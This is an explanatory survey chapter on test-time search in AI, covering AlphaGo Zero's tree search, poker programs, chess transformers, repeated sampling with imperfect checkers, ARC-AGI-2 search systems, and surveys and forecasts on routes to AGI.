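The language model's contribution is harder to isolate because removing the model would leave a different kind of system, but researchers can replace it with another. *CodeEvolve* (2025) tried several models on a circle-packing problem without retuning the system, and GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o4-mini all beat AlphaEvolve's reported result. A smaller model needed more rounds to do so. At least for this problem, any of several good models was enough.

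The need for a scorer also limits what these systems can do. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that require manual experiments, and Davis thinks the range of suitable problems is remarkably narrow. Evolving a general AI directly would require a quick and reliable test of general intelligence, and a search with thousands of attempts would find any flaw in that test. Evolving one component is much easier, because a program can check whether new training code gives the same answers in less time. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1% this way.

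## Search in games: planning with a learned evaluation

Unlike general intelligence, skill at a board game can be tested quickly and reliably, because the rules determine who has won. Board games are therefore a good place to measure what search at answer time adds to a trained network. The best-known programs are Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero, which combine search and learning, the two general methods in Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson".

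The simplest way to choose a move is to follow every possible continuation to the end of the game and work backwards, assuming each player always picks their best move. This would give perfect play, but there are far too many continuations to follow. Go starts on an empty 19 × 19 board, with 361 places for the first stone, 360 for the second and so on. The first ten moves alone allow about 3 × 10²⁵ sequences, over 50 times as many as the operations used to train Chinchilla, and a game can last for hundreds of moves.

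Two functions can shrink the search. A *policy* gives each move a probability, so the search can concentrate on the most likely moves. If it considers only three moves in each position, there are 59,049 sequences of ten moves. A value function estimates who is winning, so the search can stop long before the game ends. Chess programmers used to write value functions by hand, with points for factors such as pieces and king safety. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody found rules of this kind that worked well for Go, so Go programs had to learn their value functions.

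### One step of the search

AlphaGo Zero uses one network for both functions. For a position s, it computes (p, v) = f(s), where p lists the move probabilities and v runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how *Monte Carlo tree search* uses these outputs. For each move, the search stores its probability P, the number of visits N, and the average value Q of the positions it has led to. It then repeats four steps:

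1. **Selection.** From the current position, follow the move with the highest Q + U, and continue in this way until reaching a position that the search hasn't evaluated.
2. **Expansion.** Add that position's legal moves to the tree.
3. **Evaluation.** Run the network once to get probabilities for those moves and a value for the position.
4. **Backup.** Return along the path, adding 1 to each N and including the new value in each Q.

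U is a bonus for moves that have a high probability but few visits:

U = c × P × √(total visits to all moves from this position) / (1 + N),

where the constant c sets how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits to three moves:

| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 79 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.3 | 19 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | −0.30 | 0.67 | 0.37 |

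The search selects C, which has the worst average, because two visits are weak evidence. If the new position is worth −0.6 to the player choosing the move, C's average drops to −0.40 and its total to 0.10, so the search returns to A. If it is worth +0.6, C's average rises to 0 and its total is 0.50, so the search tries C again next.

The name "Monte Carlo" comes from older programs, which evaluated a position by playing partly random games from it to the end. AlphaGo Zero replaced those games with the network's estimate. Silver and colleagues used a Gaussian process to choose the search's settings.

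### Training on the search's results

AlphaGo Zero repeated these steps 1,600 times for each move in its training games. In the example, after the visit to C, the shares of visits are 78% for A, 19% for B and 3% for C, while the network's original probabilities were 50%, 30% and 20%. The search's shares are usually the better guide to good moves, so they become the network's training target. Gradient descent minimises

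loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + λ‖w‖²,

where z is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if they lost, π is a move's share of visits, and λ sets a small penalty on large weights w. The first term trains the value and the second trains the policy. A better network makes the next search stronger, which in turn produces better targets.

After three days of training, in which it played 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on expert human moves. This network predicted those moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

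AlphaZero applied almost the same algorithm to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, with a separately trained network for each. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports that it played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, winning 28 and drawing the rest. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. Evaluating a position with a large network takes far more computation than adding up Stockfish's handwritten features, and the two programs ran on different hardware, so the ratio of these speeds isn't the ratio of computation used.

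The match also left open which kind of search is better. Stockfish uses *alpha-beta search*, which abandons a line of play once it is provably worse than one already found. It has since replaced its handwritten evaluation with a small, fast network. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives Stockfish's April 2026 rating as 3652, against 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design.

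### How much search adds

Researchers can measure the contribution of search by switching it off and letting the trained network choose moves alone. Silver and colleagues did this for Go. For chess, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, compared networks alone with the same networks using 400 search steps per move. The ratings are comparable only within each game:

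| Program | Game | Policy alone | Value alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | 3,055 | Not reported | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero | Chess | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | Chess | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

On the scale used for Go, a lead of 200 points means winning 75% of games, or odds of 3 to 1. If the odds triple with every further 200 points, AlphaGo Zero's 2,130-point lead over its own network gives odds of about 120,000 to 1. The gains in chess are smaller, perhaps partly because strong players often draw, which compresses the ratings.

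Better networks also helped a great deal. Two design changes each improved AlphaGo by about 600 Elo points. Even without search, the network was almost as strong as the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which used search on 176 GPUs to beat the European champion. But the network had learned from millions of searches, so turning search off after training removes only part of search's contribution.

### Exchanging search for training

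In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how far training can replace search in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 small networks with AlphaZero's method. On a 9 × 9 board, he varied the number of positions searched per move from 1 to 512. With ten times more training computation, an agent could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. At that rate, an agent that needed to search 512 positions per move would need only two or three after a hundred times more training.

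Jones was surprised that the exchange was so even, because he had expected search to need much less computation. He suggests that search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. His largest training runs took about 10¹⁷ operations, while searching 64 positions with his largest network takes roughly a billion. Increasing training from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ operations would therefore save computation only after about 90 million moves. This makes extra training a better use of computation for questions that come up constantly, and search better for those that come up rarely.

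More training in these systems mostly means more search done in advance. In similar experiments with Connect Four and Pentago, *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) counts only the computation for generating games, where a search chooses every move, because updating the network takes much less. Hex on a small board is also an easy game for a computer, and a program can learn to play it almost perfectly in about three hours on one GPU. The trade-off between training and search during play could be quite different for harder problems.

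### Poker

Noam Brown, who built the leading poker programs at Carnegie Mellon University and now works at OpenAI, draws much the same lesson from poker, where some cards are hidden. In *RL for LLMs*, Brown (2026) recalls that the annual competition between poker programs had become a contest in scaling up models. In 2015 his group's program, Claudico, lost to four top professionals by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets). In 2017 its successor, Libratus, used new search methods and beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands.

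Hidden information makes search harder because the best play can depend on situations that never arise. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) illustrates this with a coin toss that only the first player sees. She can sell the coin, which earns her $0.50 if it landed heads and loses her $0.50 if it landed tails. Or she can make her opponent guess how it landed, in which case she loses $1 if he is right and wins $1 if he is wrong. His best strategy is to guess heads 25% of the time, which leaves her no better off making him guess than selling. If the two selling prices swap, he should guess heads 75% of the time, even though the guessing stage is unchanged, so a search of that stage alone couldn't find his best strategy.

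Libratus dealt with this by first computing a rough strategy for a simplified version of the whole game. During play, it worked out a more detailed strategy for the current situation, while making sure opponents couldn't gain by steering the game there. Brown and Sandholm report that repeating this second step as a hand progressed made the program much harder to exploit.

Pluribus is stronger evidence for search because it cost so little to train. According to Brown's *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games*, training Libratus took about $100,000 of computing. Training Pluribus took less than $150, yet it beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, running on 28 processor cores. During play, it looked only a limited distance ahead instead of always solving to the end of the hand. A bigger training run can't explain its success, although better training algorithms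 also helped.

### Chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues tested whether a network could play chess well without searching during the game. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To play, the transformer rates each legal move and chooses the one with the highest rating.

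The transformer reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, almost the same as AlphaZero with 400 search steps. Memorisation can't explain the puzzle result, since only about 1% of the positions were in the transformer's training data. But its rating against other programs was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs may exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more than people do, and that the two ratings may not be comparable.

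This is good evidence that a network can learn much of what a search would find, but much weaker evidence that AI can do without search. That is because Stockfish produced the 15 billion training estimates by searching for 50 milliseconds on each, or 24 years in total on one machine. Even then, the transformer didn't match Stockfish. It also sometimes failed to finish a won game, because it rated several moves equally good and kept no plan from one turn to the next. When it rated all of its top five moves almost certain to win, the researchers let Stockfish confirm this and choose among them.

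The network may do something like a search internally. Among networks with the same number of parameters, those with 8 or 16 layers solved far more puzzles than those with 2 or 4, as we would expect if each layer carried out another step of a calculation. But 32 layers did no better than 16, and deeper networks can be better for other reasons.

Ruoss and colleagues think a network trained this way is unlikely to do much better than the engine that supplied its answers. AlphaZero had no outside engine to copy, and its own search kept producing better moves for its network to learn from.

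### Learning the rules

AlphaGo Zero needs the rules of Go to work out which position follows each move. MuZero, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), learns a substitute for the rules. One network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A second takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the next hidden state, along with any immediate reward. A third predicts the policy and value from each hidden state. The tree search can then plan using only these predictions.

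MuZero learns to predict the rewards, the final results and the moves that its search chooses. It never has to reproduce the screen, so its hidden state can leave out anything that doesn't matter for planning. It resembles LeCun's JEPA in this respect, but it learns from the results of play. MuZero still had to practise in the real games, but it matched AlphaZero's superhuman level in Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record on a collection of Atari games, whose rules would be awkward to write down for a search.

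### What made search work

All of these programs could predict the effects of their moves well, using rules they were given or had learned. Accuracy matters even more for search than for ordinary prediction, because search looks for the plan with the highest predicted value. If a model greatly overestimates the value of one bad plan, search is likely to choose it. In a negotiation, for example, a planner would need a model of how the other side will respond, and it might choose an offer only because the model mispredicted the response.

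The games also had clear results for a value function to predict, such as a win or loss for AlphaGo Zero or the amount won or lost in poker. A business strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and people may still disagree about whether it succeeded.

Simulation was also fast. If AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million training games averaged 200 moves, its searches took about 1.6 trillion steps in three days. A robot or a drug trial can't come close to that speed. Brown said in Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023) that the ways of using extra computation in poker and Go had always been "relatively domain specific", and that a truly general way could unlock a lot of potential.

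## Search with language models and the case for its return

Language models may supply the general method that Brown wanted, because one model can propose answers in almost any subject. Aidan McLaughlin's essay *AI Search* (2024) suggested that giving these models search, meaning the ability to think for longer, might upend the scaling laws. People might then start automating AI research without waiting for much bigger computers.

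McLaughlin, who had worked on Leela Chess Zero, attributes its defeat by Stockfish to Stockfish's better search. Leela overtook Stockfish in 2019, and its team went on to train larger networks, but Stockfish took the title back in 2020. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) points out that Stockfish had also replaced its handwritten evaluation with a small network, which used deep learning techniques copied from Leela and was hundreds of times smaller than Leela's largest. So Stockfish already had strong search when it lost, and it won once it also had a learned evaluation. That is good evidence for combining the two, but most tasks people give language models have no evaluation nearly as reliable as a chess program's.

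### The argument

The case for search rests on four claims:

1. Trained models now produce good candidate answers.
2. In many fields, checking an answer is much easier than finding one.
3. Computation spent on answering can buy ability that would cost more to get by training.
4. Developers can train the model on what a search finds, so the next search starts from a better model.

The claim about candidates explains why search with language models took off only recently. In the Latent Space interview *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown says that GPT-2 would have gained almost nothing from longer thinking, just as a pigeon wouldn't get far at chess even if it thought for a thousand years. *Shots on Goal*, an overview of proposed routes to AGI, associates Brown mainly with the claim about checking, which it calls the generator–verifier gap.

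Brown argues that developers who could only train bigger models would run out of money before they reached superintelligence. *Search vs Training*, a note on the same website as McLaughlin's essay, is more cautious. It assumes that training and search trade off much as Jones found in Hex. In that case, if every ChatGPT user wanted more computation on every question, OpenAI might do better to train a larger model. But training a large model is slow, while someone with one hard problem can start searching right away.

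AlphaGo Zero is the precedent for training a model on the results of its own search. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers already does a simple version of this with language models. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that reasoning models are also producing better training data for their successors.

Brown doubts that language models will follow the rest of AlphaGo's path so easily. AlphaGo's developers started with human games, added search, and finally let the program learn by playing itself. Language models have been through equivalents of the first two stages. But self-play works well in Go because it leads towards a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, which is what a player wants when one side's gain is the other's loss. Mathematics has no opponent, so Brown expects the same kind of self-play to produce very odd behaviour there.

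### Asking the same question many times

The simplest search is *repeated sampling*, in which the model answers the same question again and again. If each attempt independently has a probability p of being right, the chance that k attempts include at least one right answer is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

For p = 1% and k = 250, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds is 92%. With a perfect checker to pick out a correct attempt, sampling 250 times therefore raises the success rate from 1% to 92%, using 250 times the compute.

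*Large Language Monkeys* (2024), by Bradley Brown and colleagues, drew attention to this effect. They gave a DeepSeek coding model 250 attempts at each bug in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench. It fixed 56% of the bugs at least once, compared with 15.9% on a single attempt. The best single-attempt result at the time, from stronger models, was 43%. These models are now badly out of date, but the experiment is still useful for understanding the formula.

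If every bug had had a 15.9% chance of being fixed on each attempt, 25 attempts would have fixed almost 99% of them. The model still failed on 44% after 250 attempts, so its chances must have been tiny on many bugs and high on others. An average doesn't show this variation. For example, a model with a 2% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest has an average of 1%, as in the first example, but 250 attempts will solve only about 50% of the problems instead of 92%, and further attempts will add almost nothing.

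### When the checker makes mistakes

Repeated sampling also needs something to pick out the right answer. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones, and the model is right 1% of the time. Out of 250 attempts, we would expect it to accept 2.5 right answers and 12.4 wrong ones. The chance that an accepted answer is right is therefore

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 17%.

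More attempts don't improve this figure, because they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion. For an accepted answer to be right 90% of the time, the checker could accept only about one in 900 wrong answers. If the model were right once in 1,000 attempts, the limit would be one in 9,000. So the checker has to be more accurate on problems the model solves less often.

If their mistakes were independent, two such checks would pass only 0.25% of wrong answers, and an accepted answer would be right 80% of the time. But a wrong program that passes a weak set of tests once will pass it every time, as the incomplete database schedules did in the work on evolving programs.

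People often use majority voting when they have no checker. According to Brown's lecture slides, voting raised the score of Minerva, an early language model for mathematics, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a set of competition problems, but the gains stopped before 100 samples. The most common answer is usually clear after a few dozen samples. If the right answer comes up 1% of the time and some wrong answer 2%, a larger vote only makes the wrong result more certain. Bradley Brown and colleagues found that reward models also stopped helping after a few hundred samples.

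### Checking one step at a time

Repeated sampling wastes computation because it finishes answers that went wrong early on. *Tree search* checks partial answers, drops the bad ones and extends the good ones, as Monte Carlo tree search does with positions in Go.

Checking each step as the model writes it could greatly reduce the number of steps needed. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. A complete attempt is right about 0.6% of the time, so it takes about 165 attempts, or 1,650 steps, on average to get one right answer. If a perfect checker judged each step immediately and the model retried only the wrong ones, it would need about 17 steps.

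However, a poor checker does more damage here. If it passes 20% of wrong steps, an accepted step is right 88% of the time, and all ten steps are right only 29% of the time. Half a solution is also much harder to judge than a finished one, since a strange first step may turn out to be correct.

DeepSeek ran into both difficulties when it tried tree search while developing R1. It had the model mark the steps in its reasoning, used a value model to decide which partial solutions to extend, and planned to train both models on the results, as AlphaGo Zero did. A language model chooses each token from tens of thousands, whereas a chess position offers a few dozen legal moves. DeepSeek therefore limited how far the search could branch, but the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model was also hard to train well enough to judge individual steps, and because it guided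 every step, its errors made the final answers worse.

DeepSeek concluded that tree search can improve answers if a good value model already exists, but that it remains very difficult to get the search and the model to improve each other. This is evidence mainly against the claim about training on search results, and it applies only to tree search. R1-Zero learned well from repeated sampling, which didn't require judging individual steps.

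Google DeepMind's AlphaProof got tree search to work by writing proofs in Lean, a formal language whose checker also shows exactly what remains to be proved. A half-finished proof is therefore as well defined as a position in Go. A network suggests the next step and estimates how hard the rest will be, and the search extends the most promising proofs. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. A separate program solved the geometry problem, and their combined score was at silver-medal level.

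That result took a lot of computation and some human help. People translated the problems into Lean by hand. On the hardest ones, AlphaProof generated huge numbers of variations of each problem and trained on them before returning to the original. It took up to three days, while contestants have nine hours in total. It solved neither of the two combinatorics problems.

### Long chains of reasoning

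Reasoning models mostly search in a third way, within a single long answer. They try one idea and, if it isn't working, go back and try another. OpenAI researchers describe o1 backtracking like this in a podcast by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. The models learn when to start again through reinforcement learning that rewards right answers, without anyone writing a search algorithm for them.

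Brown's slides compare a chain of reasoning with sampling in parallel. The chain uses computation more efficiently, presumably because each new idea can build on earlier failures, whereas separate attempts repeat one another's mistakes. But a chain must be written in order, which takes longer, and Brown expects the delay to become a bottleneck. Power sampling and AlphaEvolve fall between the two because they make many attempts but base new ones on earlier ones.

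A year after AlphaProof's silver medal, an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the same competition by reasoning for hours in ordinary language, without Lean. This suggests that a model doesn't always need a formal checker while answering, even for proofs, although checkable problems may have been essential to the OpenAI model's training.

### A search system on ARC-AGI-2

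*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of what search adds to strong language models. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed.

Land's system collects up to 29 candidate answers from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some come from reading the grids as text, some from viewing them as images, and some from writing a program that performs the transformation. If the first eight largely agree, the system stops there. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then act as judges. Each reads all the candidates' reasoning together and picks the two best answers, and the system adds up their choices.

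ARC Prize ran the system on puzzles that Land had never seen. The table shows the leaderboard in February 2026, when the result came out:

| System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, High | 43.3% | $1.39 |
| GPT-5.2, X-High | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, High | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's refinement system | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| Land's system | 72.9% | $38.99 |
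| Human panel | 100% | $17.00 |

The human figure means that at least two people solved each puzzle, not that a typical person solves them all. Land's system scored 20 percentage points higher than GPT-5.2 at its X-High setting, at about 20 times the cost. Some of that cost came from failed calls to OpenAI's servers. By Land's own measurement, the system scored 76.1% on the public puzzles, at $19.69 per puzzle.

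The public puzzles contain 167 test grids. At least one candidate was correct for 144 of them (86%), but the system solved only 128 (77%). For 17 grids, the judges chose wrong candidates even though a correct one was available. They also solved one grid for which every candidate was wrong, by combining parts of several.

Checking is hard here because the new grid often adds a complication that the examples lack, so a program can reproduce every example and still get the new grid wrong. In one puzzle, the examples show water flowing downwards, and the test adds walls that block it. A few candidates handled the walls correctly, but the judges chose the majority answer, which ignored the walls. An early version of the judge, which only checked whether the reasoning was logical, failed for the same reason.

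The judges still solved seven more grids than a majority vote would have. In one case, 12 candidates gave one wrong answer, 8 gave another, and only one gave the right answer. The judges identified the key disagreement, which was about what happens at the edge of the grid, and used one of their two guesses for each possibility.

Variety also mattered. One puzzle, which involves magnifying a small region, was solved by 7 of the 10 candidates that used pictures and none of the 11 that used code. Another was solved only by candidates that used code. The formula for repeated sampling treats attempts as independent, with the same chance of success, but changing how the problem is presented to the model can change that chance. Land found that asking models to refine their answers, or to follow a fixed reasoning template, made the candidates more alike and the results worse.

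Single models soon caught up, as Land had expected. Later in February, Google reported a score of 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Land thinks his method would also raise the scores of stronger models, but that its lead over the best of them will probably shrink. However, the single models also reason at length, so the comparison doesn't test search against no search and shows only that one particular arrangement outside the models lost its lead.

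### Returns that shrink and prices that fall

On the leaderboard, moving from GPT-5.2's X-High setting to GPT-5.2 Pro multiplied the cost by eight but raised the score by only 1.3 points, well within the margin of error for 120 puzzles. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 conference talk, Brown argues that a single score hides such small returns on extra spending and that evaluators should publish a curve of performance against computation.

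Alsakka (2026) measured such a curve in chess, where it is easier to hold everything else fixed. The study used one small network, with 3.45 million parameters, and changed only how much it searched. With 800 simulated lines per move, the network's rating rose by 286 points, from 2448 to 2734. After that, each doubling added about 55 points, up to 12,800 simulations, with no sign of levelling off. A player rated 55 points above an opponent scores 58% on average. Because each gain requires doubling the search, ten of them would take about 1,000 times the computation.

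This is one researcher's result for one game, posted on a chess forum. Hanley and colleagues worry that language models will behave similarly if guided search is little better than further training. Performance would then rise linearly only if generation time grew exponentially.

Falling prices offset some of this. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 each year. If prices fall tenfold in a year, the same budget buys just over three doublings of search. Brown's slides suggest a faster fall, in which an ability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year. Even at a factor of 13 a year, that 10,000-fold fall would take more than three and a half years.

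Some prices have fallen much faster than the average, though. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* gives the reported cost of o3's breakthrough on ARC-AGI-1, the original version of the test, as about $30,000 per puzzle in December 2024. Land's system, submitted a year later, scored 94.5% on that test for $11.40 per puzzle. Prices may not fall this fast elsewhere, since developers had been working hard on this kind of puzzle.

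Time is a limit as well as money. Brown points out that a model that takes three weeks to answer also takes three weeks to test, and researchers often need one result before they can design the next experiment. He calls this the strongest argument that AI progress will take a long time. According to his slides, o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes and the Olympiad model for hours, and by 2026 systems built around models were running for days or weeks. More chips let a developer run more attempts in parallel, but they do much less to speed up a single chain of thought.

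### Work that nobody can check quickly

Most skilled work has no equivalent of Lean or a test suite. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* observes that Sutton's examples all have goals that are easy to measure, such as winning at chess, while most organisations struggle to define what they want. When they settle for a rough measure, people learn to game it, and a search over thousands of candidates would exploit its flaws faster.

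Brown responds by pointing to Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that reads web pages and writes a report. Nobody has a simple way to score such a report, yet he thinks the tool does extremely well and takes this as proof that reasoning models can succeed without easily checked rewards.

He is probably right that the skills carry over. But search requires picking the best of many candidates, and a model that can write one good report may not be able to do that. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment never recommended acceptance, and a search can't use a reviewer that rejects everything to choose between drafts. For search to help, the reviewer has to be able to tell which of two bad drafts is closer to being good.

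Longer thinking also can't supply missing facts. Brown's example is someone's date of birth, which a model without web access either knows or doesn't.

### Search inside the network

If models learn to search internally, developers may not need to build search programs around them. There is some evidence of this in chess. McLaughlin recalls that Leela's larger networks seemed to look several moves ahead without any search program. In 2024, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues examined Leela's network, which processes each square of the board much as a language model processes a token. They found that the network represents good future moves, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations. Interfering with its activity on the squares where later moves would land had an unusually large effect on its output.

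*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes that this amounts to search. The post calls the question crucial to whether language models can reach human ability without new algorithms. Looking ahead along one promising line involves less than comparing many.

A reasoning model can compare many lines of thought by writing them out. The trend so far favours search that the model controls over search that programmers build around it: DeepSeek abandoned tree search, the Olympiad model did not use Lean, and single models surpassed Land's system within weeks. This would still vindicate most of McLaughlin's argument, because he defined search as thinking for longer, which these models do. They use more computation on hard questions, and they need training signals that distinguish good answers from bad ones.

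An outside checker will probably remain useful for longer than an outside search algorithm. A model can learn to explore alternatives by itself, but it can't always predict whether a long program will run correctly or an experiment will succeed. At some point it has to run the program or do the experiment to get information that internal search can't provide.

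## How likely each approach is: surveys, forecasts and what they ask

Few people who favour one of these approaches have estimated how likely it is to succeed. Most of the published numbers come from one survey and one forecasting site, and they seem to conflict. In a 2025 survey of AI researchers, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. On Metaculus, a site where volunteers forecast events, the median forecaster gave a 95% chance that the first AGI will be based on deep learning (training neural networks with many layers).

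### The published numbers

The survey appears in AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The survey's 475 respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports the 76% figure, and RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) adds that 84% thought neural networks alone would not be enough.

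Barnett's Metaculus question, *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?*, had 267 forecasters by November 2024. A play-money prediction market, *By EOY 2026, will it seem as if deep learning hit a wall*, is about a slowdown. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, gave a personal estimate on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

Words in quotation marks in the table are the original wording.

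| Date | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Survey respondents | Will "scaling up current AI approaches" yield AGI? | 76% said "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |
| March 2025 | Survey respondents | Are neural networks alone enough for AGI? | 84% said no |
| March 2025 | Survey respondents who chose reasoning (just over 55%) | What is the minimum percentage of symbolic techniques needed for human-level reasoning? | 61.8% said at least 50% |
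| March 2025 | Survey respondents who chose embodied AI (31%) | "Is artificial evolution a promising route to realizing embodied AI?" | 28% agreed and 7% strongly agreed |
| November 2024 | 267 Metaculus forecasters | "Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?" | Median 95%, mean 85.1% |
| September 2024 | 164 traders | Will it seem by the end of 2026 that deep learning had "hit a wall" by the end of 2025? | 23% |
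| September 2025 | Kokotajlo | Will "the current paradigm" peter out "over the next few years"? | 30–40% |

The market is weaker evidence about AGI than the other rows, because its question defines "hit a wall" as AI's abilities improving much more slowly than in 2021–2023. Deep learning could slow down and still reach AGI eventually, or it could keep up its pace for years and then stop short of AGI.

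A smaller market on nearly the same question, *In 2026, will it be apparent deep learning hit a non-transient wall*, stood at 21%, but its rules seem to be written backwards. The market resolves to "No" if there has been no significant progress in 2026, and to "Yes" otherwise. Two traders with the same expectations would bet in opposite directions if one read only the title and the other read the rules, so the 21% is practically meaningless.

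### How 76% and 95% fit together

The first AGI might come from scaling up present methods, from neural networks plus important new ideas, or from a system without neural networks at its core. The survey question covers the first of these outcomes. The Metaculus question covers the first two together, since a network with a new learning algorithm would presumably still count as deep learning.

A researcher might give scaling a 15% chance, neural networks plus new ideas 80%, and everything else 5%. She would tell the survey that scaling current approaches is unlikely to work, and she would answer 95% on Metaculus, the sum of the first two. Sutskever's public views are roughly similar, although he hasn't published such numbers.

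Another difference is that the Metaculus question assumes somebody will build AGI, because it is about the first one. Survey respondents who think nobody will ever build AGI would also call scaling unlikely to succeed, even though they have no alternative in mind.

Subtracting the 24% of respondents who did not call scaling unlikely to succeed from deep learning's 95% chance of success gives 71%. That is not the chance that networks plus new ideas will succeed, because the calculation subtracts a share of people from a probability.

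The survey results are compatible with very different probabilities. If the 76% who said "unlikely" or "very unlikely" meant a 40% chance on average, and the rest meant 90%, the average estimate for scaling would be 52%. If the two groups meant 5% and 60%, it would be 18%. We can't tell which is closer from the published percentages, because people use "unlikely" for anything from a very small chance to just under 50%.

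The Metaculus figure is at least a probability, but the median doesn't show that forecasters disagreed somewhat. Barnett's question had a mean of 84.8% in October 2024, about ten points below the median of 95%, and the mean was almost the same a month later. Half of the forecasts must be at or above the median, so if all forecasts count equally, the other half average only 70–75%. A substantial minority of forecasters therefore took quite seriously the possibility of something other than deep learning.

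### What counts as a new idea

People disagree about which developments count as scaling and which count as new ideas. Genewein and colleagues would count continual learning as an evolution of the current paradigm, while others would call it a breakthrough. Press reports have made the distinction less clear. The Decoder's headline replaces "current AI approaches" with "language models", and TechSpot says the survey question is about adding more computing power and data to current models. Someone who thinks reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are essential might well answer yes to the original question and no to TechSpot's version.

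Readers of the forum LessWrong divided the possibilities more precisely in November 2020. They forecast separately whether AGI would come from deep learning "with small variations", from one to three more insights "on a similar level to deep learning", or only after more than three such insights. They defined AGI as a single system that at least matches any human at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks.

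These options exclude one another, so each reader's forecasts for them should add up to no more than 100%. They also distinguish one missing idea from many, which neither the survey nor Metaculus does. But the readers still had to decide how big an idea must be to count as an insight. One counted a successor to backpropagation as big enough and a breakthrough in active learning (letting the learner choose its own data) as too small, and was unsure about automated architecture design. Another thought deep learning was so important that they were surprised how many people expected to need more insights of that size.

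The readers were given one example of small variations, "GPT-N + RL + scaling", meaning a later GPT model with reinforcement learning and more computation. That is a fair description of today's reasoning models, so someone who answered "small variations" in 2020 could claim to have predicted them. A critic who thinks of scaling as pre-training alone could say that the same models needed something new.

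### Networks alone, or networks with symbols

The 84% figure doesn't fit neatly into the three outcomes either, because a system could have a neural network at its core and still rely on symbolic parts, such as logical rules or ordinary computer code. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, a reprint of a *Nature* article from November 2025, counts both AlphaGo and a language model that answers questions by writing and running Python as hybrids. By that broad definition, an agent that runs its own code is not a neural network alone, so even a supporter of scaling could agree with the 84%.

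The hybrid is attractive mainly because it may need less data. Jiayuan Mao, a researcher quoted in the article, uses a neural network to recognise coloured objects and a symbolic algorithm to answer questions about how they are related. She says a pure network would need 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, while her system needs a tenth as many, and reaches 92% with a hundredth. This is a big reduction, but somebody can easily write the rules beforehand for questions like "is the rubber object behind the green object?"

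LeCun and Sutton both criticize language models, but neither supports neurosymbolic methods as the remedy. Scientific American reports that LeCun calls these methods "incompatible" with the way networks learn. Sutton thinks that adding a more manually crafted element is "probably a mistake", for the reasons he gave in "The Bitter Lesson".

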